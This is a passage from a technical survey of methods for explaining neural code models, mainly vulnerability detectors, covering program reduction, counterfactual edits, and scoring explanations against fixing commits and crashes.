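An Android programmer might recognise this method from `setContentView` or `savedInstanceState`, and any Java programmer could guess the name from the call to `super`. SIVAND removes all three, leaving a call to something else named `onCreate` as the only clue. SIVAND only requires that the top prediction stay the same, and the score rises from 0.46 to 0.86 while it is still removing code, so the score isn't simply a measure of how much evidence remains.

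This proves that the fragment is sufficient for the prediction, but not that code2vec relied on the `onCreate` call when it was given the whole method. If someone deleted only that call, the model might still predict `onCreate` because of `savedInstanceState`. Rabin and colleagues conclude only that the model didn't need the Android features, even if it detected them.

They tested SIVAND on four models. Two, code2vec and the related code2seq, predict the names of Java methods. The other two, a recurrent network and a transformer, look for wrongly used variables in Python functions and point to the right ones. For correct predictions, SIVAND removed an average of 62% and 61% of the tokens for the naming models, and 94% and 89% for the other two. The last two figures exclude the variables, which SIVAND had to keep because each was a possible answer. Inputs with wrong predictions shrank about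 as much as those with correct ones (64.8% against 62.9%), so a model that needs only a small fragment is not necessarily mistaken.

Shrinking the same function for two models can show that they use different evidence. One Python function used `mtime` where it should have used `name`. The shortened version for the recurrent network mostly kept the call containing the wrong variable. The version for the transformer kept a later line that assigns `mtime` a value, which is odd because the function has already used `mtime` by then. A programmer would accept either as a reason to suspect a bug.

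The method works less well when the evidence isn't in any particular place. If a detector relied on the number of lines in a function, for example, SIVAND would either barely shrink the function or leave lines whose content didn't affect the prediction.

### Following the grammar

Delta debugging ignores syntax. For code2vec, SIVAND generated about 351 candidates per method, and only 37 of them parsed. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) replaced delta debugging with Perses, which parses the program into a tree and removes whole branches. Perses keeps a removal only if the remaining code is grammatical and the prediction stays the same, and it repeats this until it can remove nothing more. On 350 Java methods, it removed on average 20% more tokens than SIVAND. For methods of around 100 lines, it took about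 8 minutes instead of 17.

Perses solves the syntax problem, but its result can still be unlike normal code and is only one of several possible results. The researchers tried three ways of shrinking a method that code2seq had correctly named `main`. Removing characters left a call to something named `Main`, removing tokens left the argument `args`, and removing branches left the method's signature. They present these results as multiple explanations of one prediction, which seems right. But a user who ran only one of the tools could easily mistake one sufficient fragment for the whole reason.

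The Perses study offers some evidence on whether the surviving tokens matter in the full method. For each of ten common method names, the researchers listed the tokens that survived in at least half of the shrunken methods. They then renamed variables in the original methods to `var`, one at a time. With code2seq and Perses, renaming changed the prediction 14% of the time across all variables and 38% of the time for variables on the list. So the surviving variables matter more than most, but renaming one usually left the prediction unchanged.

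The same paper mentions that Suneja and colleagues applied this method to vulnerability detection. They shrank the code, checked whether the vulnerability was still there, and concluded that the model had learned noise in the dataset. For the detector in the running example, shrinking `parse_header` could remove the call to `strcpy`, and therefore the vulnerability, but leave the name.

### Requiring that the model also needs the code

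In *WheaCha*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) argue that a sufficient fragment may have nothing to do with the prediction. For example, a graph network called seq-GNN correctly predicts the name `addItem` for a Java method that inserts an item into a list. It makes the same prediction from the method's last statement alone, `log("Add item;");`. But deleting that statement from the full method hardly changes the model's probabilities. A search like SIVAND's could therefore return the log statement as its explanation, although the model doesn't need it. Wang and colleagues report that removing SIVAND's fragments from the original programs almost never changed the prediction.

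They therefore look for the smallest part of the program that passes two tests, which they call the wheat, and they call the rest chaff. The model has to make the same prediction from the wheat alone, and a different prediction from the program without it. In the example, `mItems.add();` passes both tests, because seq-GNN still predicts `addItem` from that expression alone and predicts `retQueue` when it is missing.

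These are yes-or-no versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, applied to the same piece of code. In the earlier function with two separate buffer overflows, neither highlight would pass, because each did well on only one of the two measures. The smallest sets that pass contain three lines, both lines of one overflow and one line of the other. There are four such sets, and all satisfy the definition equally well.

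Wang and colleagues can't rely on delta debugging to find the wheat. It works well only if adding code to a fragment that passes the tests gives another that passes, and neural networks don't behave that way. In the `addItem` example, delta debugging stopped at a fragment with two unnecessary statements, because removing either one alone changed the prediction.

Their procedure has two stages. The first, Reduce, tries each statement alone, then every pair, and so on, and stops at the smallest size where some combination passes both tests. In over a million programs it never had to go beyond three statements, which kept the search manageable. The second stage, Mutate, deletes pieces of those statements, such as arguments, as long as both tests still hold. When it can't delete a token, it tries replacing it with a name the model has never seen. In an expression like `foo.bar`, the prediction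 may depend on the code reading some field of `foo`, but not on that field being called `bar`.

Wang and colleagues ran this on code2vec, on seq-GNN, on a graph network that finds misused variables in C#, and on CodeBERT, which they used to write documentation for Java methods. The wheat averaged between 5.7 and 9.9 tokens, depending on the model and dataset. In roughly half to three quarters of programs, it consisted only of identifiers. The two graph networks also receive edges that represent data flow and similar relations. These edges are the main attraction of using a graph, yet fewer than 3% of the two networks' predictions had wheat that depended on one.

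These searches depend on predictions for off-distribution fragments, as the ablation tests do. Wang and colleagues addressed this by generating similar fragments from the training programs and adding them to the training data. They recruited 458 students and 84 developers to label the fragments. A fragment kept its original label if two people agreed that the label still fit, and otherwise it got a new one. After retraining, the search found exactly the same wheat as before for 92.5% to 97.3% of test programs, while SIVAND's fragments stayed the same for only 38% to 46%.

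Some of that stability may come from the retraining itself. If people accept `mItems.add();` as an example of `addItem`, training on it teaches the model to make that prediction from that fragment, so the search is more likely to find it again. Still, the agreement is high enough that odd behaviour on odd input is unlikely to explain most of the wheat. SIVAND's lower figure is harder to interpret because, when many fragments are sufficient, a slight change in the model can easily lead the search to a different fragment.

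### Do attribution methods find the same code?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods recover the wheat. They marked the highest-scoring tokens in each program and calculated the percentage of programs in which those tokens included all of the wheat. The table gives this percentage for marking half of the tokens and for marking 90%.

| Model | Integrated gradients, 50% | Integrated gradients, 90% | Attention, 50% | Attention, 90% | SHAP, 50% | SHAP, 90% |
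|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 13.85 | 27.93 | 62.50 | 69.22 | 6.37 | 55.19 |
| seq-GNN | 10.17 | 25.54 | 51.27 | 60.14 | 12.02 | 60.58 |
| GGNN (misused variables) | 9.23 | 23.18 | 52.53 | 61.21 | 11.72 | 65.23 |
| CodeBERT | 13.12 | 29.50 | 52.02 | 63.12 | 15.67 | 73.56 |

Attention covered the wheat far more often than the other two methods until the methods could mark nearly every token. With only the top 10% of tokens, it covered the wheat in 38% to 53% of programs, against at most about 8% for the other two. This fits SIVAND's results, where 64% to 86% of the surviving tokens were also among those with the highest attention.

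Integrated gradients does much better than chance with half of the tokens but, strangely, worse than chance with 90% of them. A random half would contain all of a seven-token wheat less than 1% of the time. A random 90% would contain it about 48% of the time, but integrated gradients does so less than 30% of the time. It seems to rank part of the wheat near the very bottom. Punctuation may be one reason. The expression `mItems.add();` contains a full stop, brackets and a semicolon. If the count of wheat tokens includes those, an explainer that scored `mItems` and `add` highly but gave the brackets a score of zero would still fail.

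The table shows that a user can't assume that the top of an attribution list contains everything the prediction needs. But it isn't a faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues say they expected the poor results, since attribution methods define importance differently. An attribution could also favour a different set of tokens that is just as small and passes both tests. Integrated gradients did well in Warnecke and colleagues' ablation tests.

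The evidence for the wheat itself is stronger. Wang and colleagues spent almost three months of computing time trying every smaller combination of tokens for 79,208 predictions and never found one that passed. They say they compared attribution methods on the same programs, but they list different models for the two experiments, so it is unclear exactly which programs the percentages cover.

They also used wheat to retrieve similar methods from the training data, and showed the results to 32 data scientists. The participants rated the accuracy of these explanations at 4.5 out of 5 but their comfort with using the model at only 3.1. Some said an accurate explanation wasn't much help when the model seemed to predict from almost random features of the text. That reaction is reasonable, and a more plausible explanation might have hidden the problem.

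### Replacing tokens until the prediction flips

Counterfactual searches look for the smallest edit that changes the model's prediction. Cito and colleagues wanted edits that a programmer might have made. They hide one or more tokens, use a masked language model (one trained to fill in hidden tokens, like CodeBERT) to suggest replacements, and run the classifier on each result. The search begins with single tokens. If no replacement flips the prediction, it takes the most promising candidate and adds another token. It also changes all occurrences of an identifier together, because users found it confusing when a class had one name in the import and another in the code.

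In one illustration, a model predicts that a code change will slow a program down. Replacing the new call to `genHandle` with a call to `genSimple` flips the prediction, so the developer can look at that call first and ignore the other additions. The flip proves that this edit matters for this input, but other edits might flip the prediction too. It also doesn't show whether the model associated `genHandle` with slow code or `genSimple` with fast code.

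Cito and colleagues require a counterfactual explanation to flip the prediction, look natural, and change the correct answer. They use the last condition to rule out adversarial examples, which are edits that fool a model without changing anything relevant. But this condition can conflict with faithfulness. Renaming `parse_header` to `show_title` doesn't count as an explanation because the overflow is still there, even though the edit exposes what the imaginary detector relies on.

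In practice the algorithm can't enforce the condition because it has no access to the correct answer, so it would return the renaming if the search found it. Cito and colleagues suggest that such results can be useful, because an edit that makes no sense to the user is a hint that the prediction is wrong.

They applied the method to three models used in code review at Facebook. These predict whether a change will hurt performance, whether its test plan needs a screenshot, and whether it spreads untrusted data. Three engineers and researchers looked at 30 predictions with their counterfactuals. They found the explanations useful in 25 cases and correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26. There was no comparison group without explanations, so we don't know how many they would have judged correctly anyway. The participants also complained about some edits. One replacement called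 a method that doesn't exist on that class, so a masked language model doesn't always keep the code natural.

Cito and colleagues also compared the counterfactuals with reasons that experts had written for the untrusted-data task. They began with 30 code changes and kept the 11 for which their method could flip the prediction by replacing at most five tokens. In 10 of the 11, at least one of the top five counterfactuals shared half or more of its tokens with the expert's reason. They also ran SEDC, which removes tokens until the prediction flips, and it found nothing for four of the 11. Their method matched or beat SEDC in 10 cases, and SEDC matched or beat it in two.

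I wouldn't put much weight on that score. It comes from 11 cases where the new method was already known to work, and an explanation had to agree with the expert to win, which tests plausibility. The 19 discarded cases are at least as informative. They suggest that many of this model's predictions have no short counterfactual, or at least none that this search can find. Where counterfactuals existed, there were often many. One change had 124, but users never saw more than five for any prediction.

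### Cutting edges in the program graph

If a detector reads code as a graph, a researcher can edit the graph directly. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents CFExplainer, which looks for a few control-flow or data-flow edges whose removal makes the detector call a vulnerable function safe. The paper's example is a real overflow in the video library FFmpeg, which reads a chunk size from a web server without checking for negative values. A factual explainer, which looks for the part of the graph that supports the prediction, might highlight the later lines that write to the buffer. Cutting the edge that carries the chunk size into the next calculation would point the developer to the source of the bad value.

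Trying all combinations of edges would take far too long. CFExplainer instead gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

loss = α × P(original label | edited graph) + (1 − α) × distance(edited graph, original graph)

The first term pushes the detector away from its original prediction, and the second keeps the graph close to the original. A larger α puts more emphasis on changing the prediction. CFExplainer then removes the edges with the lowest weights, eight by default, and returns them as the explanation. Because the search uses fractional weights and the number of edges is fixed in advance, removing these edges isn't guaranteed to flip the prediction, and they may not be the smallest set that would. A second step can try all combinations of the selected edges and list those that flip the prediction.

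Chu and colleagues trained four graph-based detectors, with accuracies of 71% to 72%, and compared CFExplainer with six factual explainers. Their most relevant measure for faithfulness is the share of explanations whose removal changes the prediction. CFExplainer scored highest on all four detectors at every explanation size tested, as expected, since it is the only one of the seven that searches for this kind of change. Someone who wants to find edges the detector needs should therefore search for them directly rather than assume that a factual explainer has found them.

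CFExplainer has a slim lead on a measure of correctness, which Chu and colleagues defined as how often an explanation included a line that the developers changed to fix the vulnerability. It scored 61.2% on the first detector, against 59.1% for the best factual explainer. It tied on the second at 61.3%, led by 60.1% to 54.9% on the third, and was less than a point ahead on the fourth. The paper's headline improvements, of up to 28% in this measure, are relative to the average of all six competitors. Chu and colleagues also tuned α for each detector to get the best performance, but took the competitors' settings from earlier work. This difference in tuning could easily account for gaps of one or two points.

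An edge that CFExplainer removes may not correspond to any edit a programmer could make. In `parse_header`, an edge connects the array on line 3 with the copy into it on line 4. CFExplainer could delete this edge while both lines still mention `field`, but no C function has such a graph. The detector's prediction does change, but in response to an impossible program, so a developer still has to work out what change to the code, if any, would have the same effect.

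Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024) combine the two kinds of search in *Coca*. Their explainer looks for a part of the graph that preserves the prediction when kept and changes it when removed, much as WheaCha does for program text. They reason that factual explanations tend to include too much, while counterfactual ones can be so small that they miss some of the vulnerable statements.

Before explaining a detector, however, they retrain it. They rewrite each training function in ways that don't alter what it does, such as renaming functions and variables, swapping independent statements, or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The training then pulls the detector's internal representations of equivalent versions together and pushes those of dissimilar functions apart. This is meant to stop small, irrelevant edits from changing the prediction, because an explainer that works by editing the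 input would otherwise pick up their effects. They apply this training to three detectors, Devign, ReVeal and DeepWukong.

This could improve the detector in the running example. After training on many functions with random names, it would probably rely less on `parse_header`. But, as with ROAR, the explanation then describes the retrained detector rather than the one a team may already have deployed. Coca also counts an explanation as effective if it covers the statements that make up the vulnerability, which tests correctness rather than faithfulness.

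### Counterfactuals that a language model writes itself

Instead of searching for an edit, a user can ask a large language model to change the function just enough that the model would no longer classify it as vulnerable. The edit is a form of written reasoning, and the user can easily check it by giving the edited function to the same model in a new conversation and seeing whether the answer changes.

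Studies from 2025 and 2026 on general tasks found that models are often bad at making small edits that flip their own answer. Many of their edits don't flip it, and many of those that do are much larger than necessary. An oversized edit can be as uninformative as a failed one. If a model renames `parse_header`, adds a length check and rewrites the copy as a loop, the user can't tell from a flipped answer which of the three changes mattered.

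There seems to be no published test of this kind on code, although it would take little effort to run. The obvious edit for a model to propose is a repair, but there is some reason to expect that repairs would not change the prediction. The model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned still flagged nearly all the patched functions as vulnerable. If that model gave the patch as its counterfactual, the explanation would describe what makes the code safe but would nearly always be wrong about what changes the model's prediction.

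## Comparing explanations with the lines known to be vulnerable

Ablation tests and edit searches run the model again on changed code. Comparing the explanation with the lines that contain the vulnerability takes less computation, because the model doesn't have to be rerun. Public datasets make this easy, because they record where developers fixed thousands of old vulnerabilities. The comparison directly measures whether the explanation is correct. How much it shows about faithfulness depends on what the detector relied on, which is unknown.

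### Where the reference lines come from

Most reference lines, the lines recorded as vulnerable, come from commits that fixed a vulnerability. Dataset builders link entries in the public CVE database of vulnerabilities to the commits that fixed them, then compare each function before and after the fix. BigVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from 348 projects, was built this way. Any line that the developer deleted or changed becomes a reference line. Some fixes only add code, so researchers often include existing lines that depend on the added code, either for a value they use or for whether they run.

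The reference lines depend on how one developer chose to repair the code. If she replaces the `strcpy` in `parse_header` with a bounded copy, the reference line is line 4. If she sizes the array to fit the text, it is line 3. If she inserts a length check that returns early, she changes neither line, and the rule about dependencies selects lines 4 and 5, although line 5 only prints the result.

SARD, a collection of mostly synthetic test programs, marks the line that triggers the vulnerability instead. *Beyond Fidelity* distinguishes triggering lines from fixing lines, which can be completely different. In one SARD function, the triggering line is a `memmove` that reads about 100 characters from an array that holds 50, while the fix changes the three lines that allocate and fill the array. The `memmove` is identical in the vulnerable and repaired versions, so a detector that can tell them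 apart must also be using something else.

Commits also contain changes unrelated to the vulnerability. Tung, Du and colleagues (2025), in *UNTRUSTVUL*, tried to remove these from BigVul's training data. They had a language model compare each change with the vulnerability's description and the commit message, which cut 8,736 vulnerable functions to 4,695. They then kept only functions where a static analysis tool (a program that checks code without running it) reported a problem in the changed code, which left 2,706. The second filter probably removed many real vulnerabilities, because such tools miss a lot, but the first had already removed nearly half of the functions. *Beyond Fidelity* cites an estimate by Croft and colleagues that between 20% and 71% of vulnerability labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

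Some functions can't be classified as vulnerable or safe from their own code alone. One SARD function copies 100 characters into a buffer that its caller allocated. Whether the copy overflows the buffer depends on the caller, and the dataset contains the same function with both labels.

### Scoring the overlap

Let E be the lines an explanation marks and G the reference lines. Researchers mostly use three scores:

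- a top-k hit, which requires at least one of the k highest-ranked lines to be in G
- coverage = |E ∩ G| / |G|
- intersection over union (IoU) = |E ∩ G| / |E ∪ G|

Suppose the fix for `parse_header` changed lines 3 and 4, and a tool marks lines 1, 4 and 5. This counts as a top-3 hit because line 4 is in both sets. Coverage is 1/2 because the tool found one of the two reference lines. IoU is 1/4 because the two sets share one of the four distinct lines they contain.

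These numbers mean little without a baseline. Three lines drawn at random from the six would score a hit 80% of the time and have an average coverage of 1/2. Their average IoU would be 0.28, slightly better than the tool's.

### What a score can mean

The same score can arise in several ways, as these variations on `parse_header` show.

| The detector relies on | The explainer marks | The fixing commit changed | Overlap | Why |
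|---|---|---|---|---|
| the unchecked copy | line 4 | line 4 | high | detector, explainer and reference line are all sound |
| the function's name | line 1 | line 4 | low | the detector uses a spurious feature |
| the unchecked copy | line 5 | line 4 | low | the explanation is unfaithful |
| the unchecked copy | line 4 | line 5, in an unrelated edit | low | the reference line is wrong |
| the function's name | line 4 | line 4 | high | the explanation is unfaithful but finds the bug |
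| the word `strcpy`, even in safe code | line 4 | line 4 | high | the explanation is faithful, but the detector would also flag safe copies |

Low overlap can therefore come from a fault in either the detector or the explainer. Even when overlap is high, the detector may not have relied on the bug, since an explainer that ignored the detector and highlighted every `strcpy` would still score well on buffer overflows.

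### When fidelity and coverage come apart

*Beyond Fidelity* measures how much the code marked by an explainer affects the detector and how much that code overlaps with reference lines. The researchers ran five explainers on four graph-based detectors, and five on three detectors that read tokens in sequence. They used BigVul and six categories of weakness from SARD, and explained only vulnerable functions that the detector had correctly flagged. For the sequence detectors, fidelity is the fall in the detector's score after altering the k highest-ranked tokens. Coverage is the share of the tokens on the reference lines that appear among those k.

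The table gives the results on SARD for seven tokens, with coverage of fixing lines. The last row is the coverage an explainer would get if all seven tokens were on fixing lines.

| Explainer | TokenLSTM: fidelity | coverage | SySeVR: fidelity | coverage | VulDeePecker: fidelity | coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| LRP | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
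| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| DeepLift | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Random tokens | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Best possible | | 0.85 | | 0.86 | | 0.83 |

On SySeVR, DeepLift has the lowest fidelity of the five explainers but the highest coverage. On VulDeePecker, it has the lowest fidelity and the lowest coverage, and its coverage is worse than random.

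The gap is starker on BigVul's real code. Altering the seven tokens that LIME picked for VulDeePecker lowered the score by 0.39 on average, compared with 0.01 for random tokens. LIME had evidently found tokens that affect the prediction, but they covered just 3% of the tokens on fixing lines, where the developers made the repair, and random tokens covered the same share. The graph-based detectors show a similar pattern. For two of the four, Reveal and Devign, all five graph explainers covered less of the fixing lines than random nodes did.

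Token coverage underrates concise explanations. In the SARD function with the `memmove`, the fix replaces 50 with 100 on three lines. An explainer that marked only the three 50s would identify every difference between the two versions, but its coverage would be low because those lines contain many other tokens.

The researchers conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for assessing explanations of vulnerability detectors, since code unrelated to the vulnerability can change the prediction. This is a good reason not to use fidelity to judge whether an explanation locates the bug, but it doesn't undermine fidelity as evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a bad detector should have high fidelity and low coverage. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rigorously study whether the explanations accurately describe the models.

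### Judging the detector by its attributions

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, use overlap to assess the detector instead of the explainer. Their score, Detection Alignment (DA), avoids having to choose a number of lines to mark. They add up the attributions of the tokens on each line l and rescale the totals to a relevance r between 0 and 1. They set g to 1 for reference lines and 0 for all others, and compute

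DA = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

The score is the total relevance on the reference lines, divided by the sum of the number of reference lines and the total relevance on all other lines. A perfect score is 1, and a vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0.

They fine-tuned the transformers CodeBERT, LineVul (based on CodeBERT) and CodeT5-Small on each of three datasets and tested them all on BigVul. They measured relevance using attention from the first and last layers, integrated gradients, and AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. The table leaves out last-layer attention, which gave similar values.

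| Training data | Model | F1 | DA, first-layer attention | DA, AttnLRP | DA, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

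Models trained on PrimeVul, the third dataset, scored close to zero, partly because they missed many vulnerable functions. Pintore and colleagues conclude that these detectors' predictions depend mostly on non-vulnerable lines.

The scores are low, but they are hard to interpret because DA can be low even when the explanation ranks the reference line first. In one example, the reference line is a `strcpy` with a relevance of 0.35, and the function's DA is 0.042. If the `strcpy` had been the most relevant line, with a relevance of 1, and all else were equal, DA would have risen only to 0.12, about the same as the averages in the table, because small amounts of relevance on many lines add up in the denominator. The study does not report DA for random attributions, which would show how much the formula itself lowers the scores.

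Length is another problem, because the models read at most 510 tokens and 426 of the roughly 1,000 vulnerable test functions are longer. If the reference line is past that limit, the detector never receives it, so no faithful explanation could mark it.

In the `strcpy` example, CodeBERT's attention gave more relevance to a `memcpy` a few lines later than to the `strcpy`. Of the 10,018 vulnerable functions in its training data, 766 contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`, so Pintore and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. This is reasonable, but the comparison also needs the frequency of `memcpy` in the safe functions. Replacing the `memcpy` and running the model again would test the explanation more directly.

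### Filtering out alerts with irrelevant highlights

Tung and colleagues built UntrustVul, a two-stage tool, to warn developers about alerts whose highlighted lines are unrelated to any vulnerability. It has to work without reference lines because nobody has them for new code.

First, three language models for code, trained on lines from the cleaned BigVul data, vote on whether each highlighted line looks clearly harmless on its own. Second, UntrustVul builds a graph of the function's data and control dependencies and checks whether each harmless-looking line leads to a risky one. A declaration such as `char field[16]` may look harmless but still matter because of a copy later in the function.

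The tool then adds up each line's contribution to get a trust score. A risky line contributes its own share of the attribution. A harmless-looking line that leads to a risky one contributes its share plus the risky line's share, divided by one plus the number of steps between them. Other lines contribute nothing.

One of the paper's examples is a function that opens a file without checking whether the path is a link to another file. LineVul correctly flagged it with nearly 100% confidence. But it gave only 8% of its attention to the `fopen` call on line 7, and most of the rest to lines that can't affect that call. The only other line that counts toward the trust score is the condition on line 3, which decides whether line 7 runs and got 6%. The score is (0.06 + 0.08)/2 + 0.08 = 0.15, which marks the alert as untrustworthy.

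The imaginary detector in the running example would probably not be caught. Suppose a faithful attribution gives 90% to line 1, which contains the function's name, and 10% to the copy on line 4. Line 1 also declares the parameter `input`, which line 4 copies, so line 1 is one step from the risky line. The score is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 + 0.1 = 0.6, four times as high as in the `fopen` example. Because the tool compares whole lines, it can't distinguish reliance on the name from reliance on the parameter.

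The evaluation covered about 115,000 alerts from four detectors on four datasets. The researchers labelled an alert untrustworthy if the IoU between its highlighted lines and the reference lines was 0.5 or less. This threshold is strict, because an alert that highlights the only reference line and one other line has an IoU of exactly 0.5 and fails. By this standard, 64% to 93% of alerts were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset. The detectors' confidence was almost unrelated to IoU, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.11, so developers can't use it to identify the alerts that highlight the right lines.

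UntrustVul's F1 scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, but when 90% of alerts are untrustworthy, labeling every alert untrustworthy would score about 0.95. The area under the curve (AUC) is more informative. It is the probability that the tool ranks a random untrustworthy alert as less trustworthy than a random trustworthy one, and 0.5 is chance. UntrustVul's AUC was between 0.72 and 0.88, which is useful but far from reliable.

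Tung and colleagues also tested three baselines that apply code changes devised by Rahman and colleagues, such as renaming variables, and call an alert untrustworthy if the prediction changes. UntrustVul beat these by 21 to 59 percentage points in AUC, but the AUC here measures how well each method predicts line overlap. If renaming a variable changes the prediction, that is direct evidence that the detector relied on the name, regardless of overlap, so the baselines' low scores don't show that they are poor tests of reliance. Tung and colleagues say they are judging plausibility, and they rely on the explainer that produced the highlights to make them faithful.

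### Using crashes instead of commits

Ganz, Rall and colleagues, in *Hunting for Truth*, replace the lines in a fixing commit with the place where the program actually crashes. They use a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. A directed fuzzer favours inputs that bring execution closer to chosen lines, and here the explanation chooses them. When the program crashes, the researchers replay the crash in a debugger that stops at each highlighted line. They then compute three measures:

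- the number of distinct crashes relative to the number of execution paths the fuzzer found
- how many highlighted lines run before the crash
- how many statements run between a highlighted line and the crash

They applied this to Devign and ReVeal with four explainers, and to LineVul and VulDeeLocator, which produce their own line scores. The test programs were old versions of three open-source libraries, Libxml2, Libming and Giflib, and each run was given an hour. They still used the commits that fixed the vulnerabilities to choose which versions to test, but not to decide which lines counted as correct. The explainers made for graphs outperformed the others by these measures. Ganz and colleagues say this contradicts earlier studies that chose explainers by ablation and similar criteria.

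In one Libxml2 vulnerability, the lines changed by the fixing commit differ from the line that crashes. The program measures a string by adding one to a counter for each character. If the string is long enough, the counter overflows and the length becomes negative. The program then reserves too little memory on line 26 and crashes in a `memcpy` on line 31. The developers' fix adds a check on lines 24 and 25, so it changes neither the line with the counter nor the line that crashes.

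For ReVeal's prediction on this code, SmoothGrad highlighted the counter on line 6 and a `return` statement on line 8, while GNNExplainer highlighted line 26. ReVeal stopped flagging the code when lines 6 and 8 were removed, but not when line 26 was. Ganz and colleagues prefer GNNExplainer's highlight because it is closer to the crash, and they consider the ablation result misleading. GNNExplainer's highlight is better for a programmer looking for the bug, but the ablation better supports SmoothGrad's as an explanation of ReVeal's prediction.

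The fuzzer can test whether a highlight is correct, but not whether it reflects the detector's reasoning, because the crash would be the same whichever detector had flagged the code. A crash is harder to dispute than a commit as evidence of a vulnerability. An hour without a crash doesn't show that the highlight is wrong, since the fuzzer may never have reached the right state. Some vulnerabilities don't cause crashes, and the unsafe `fopen` call is probably one of them.

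### A test that needs neither assumption

Pintore and colleagues assume that the attribution is faithful and use it to judge the detector. UntrustVul relies on the same assumption when it labels an alert untrustworthy. Studies that score explainers by coverage or by distance to a crash instead assume that the detector relies on the bug, because otherwise a faithful explainer would not be expected to mark it. More overlap scores cannot test either assumption. Pintore and colleagues recognise this and suggest separate tests of attribution quality to tell a misaligned model from a bad explanation.

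The independent evidence has to come from editing the code and running the detector, without using an explainer. A researcher would repair only the bug, then compare the change in the detector's score with the changes caused by equally large, harmless edits elsewhere. If only the repair lowers the score, the detector relies on something in the repaired lines, and an explanation that omits them is incomplete. If the repair makes no difference, a highlight on those lines is suspect. Ablating whatever the explainer marked instead of the repaired lines would then show whether the detector relies on that code.

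*Beyond Fidelity* includes several parts of this test. In one experiment, the researchers masked the reference lines. On two weakness categories from SARD, masking the fixing lines lowered the average score by 0.18 for Reveal, 0.21 for IVDetect and 0.53 for TokenLSTM. Masking the triggering lines lowered it by only 0.09, 0.03 and 0.14, respectively. So TokenLSTM at least seems to use the fixing lines, although the researchers did not compare these results with masking other lines of the same length.

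The researchers also repaired correctly flagged SARD functions by hand, 100 for each weakness category, in ways that the training data did not contain. For instance, where the original fix enlarged the array, one new fix copied fewer characters. The seven detectors correctly classified only 10% to 32% of the repaired functions as not vulnerable. They had apparently learned what the usual fix looks like. This is strong evidence that they rely on spurious features, and it doesn't depend on any attribution method.

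A preprocessing flaw exposed another spurious feature, the numbers assigned to variables. DeepWuKong, like some other detectors, replaces variable names with numbered symbols, and the flaw gave the same variable different numbers in the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function. DeepWuKong classified both versions correctly, but when the researchers changed the numbering, it misclassified both.

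For a third result, the researchers altered one to three random tokens or graph nodes at a time. Of the changes that flipped a prediction, 43% to 90%, depending on the detector, touched neither a triggering nor a fixing line. But reference lines are usually a small part of a function, so most random changes would miss them. The result therefore shows that changing other code can flip predictions, but doesn't establish that this code matters more than the reference lines.

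Researchers can also test an explainer by changing the detector it explains. The researchers retrained four detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that differed mainly in the fixing lines, which should make those lines more important to the model. They compared explainers on three of the four. When the explainers marked seven nodes, GradCAM's coverage of the fixing lines rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on Reveal, while PGExplainer's fell from 0.65 to 0.50. This would favour GradCAM if Reveal had come to rely more on those lines, but masking them changed Reveal's score slightly less than before (0.15, down from 0.18). It is therefore unclear which explainer better reflected the change in the model.

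Planting a feature would settle this more cleanly. One could give a parameter in every vulnerable training function the same unusual name, train the detector, and then rename the parameter in test functions to confirm that the predictions change with the name. The right explanation would then be known in advance, without relying on commits or crashes to identify it.

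## Attributions for code generators, and comparison with programmers

Ablation tests and edit searches depend on tracking a model's score or predicted label. A code generator outputs a whole program rather than a score or label, so a researcher first has to choose what to explain, which could be one token, the text of the whole program, or what the program does when it runs.

### Choosing what to explain

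Suppose a prompt has three parts: "Write `last(items)`", "Return the final item of the list" and "Use a negative index". The model writes:

```python
def last(items):
    return items[-1]
```

The third part of the prompt probably explains why the model wrote the minus sign, because without that part the model might have written `items[len(items) - 1]`. Hardly anything in the prompt explains the closing bracket, since the model had already written an opening bracket and had to close it. The third part matters a little to the text of the whole function, because removing it changes one expression. It doesn't matter at all to the function's behaviour, because both versions return the same item for every non-empty list and raise the same error for an empty one. Each of these answers could be faithful, even though they differ.

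Another option is to keep the original program fixed and measure how much less likely it becomes when part of the prompt is missing. The log-probability of a program y given a prompt x is a sum over its tokens:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This gives a single score for the whole program, so the usual ablation tests apply. But the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, which reveal much of the answer. For example, after `items[-`, the model can predict `1` with little information from the prompt. The method also requires token probabilities, which users of commercial models often can't get.

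### Scoring the parts of a prompt

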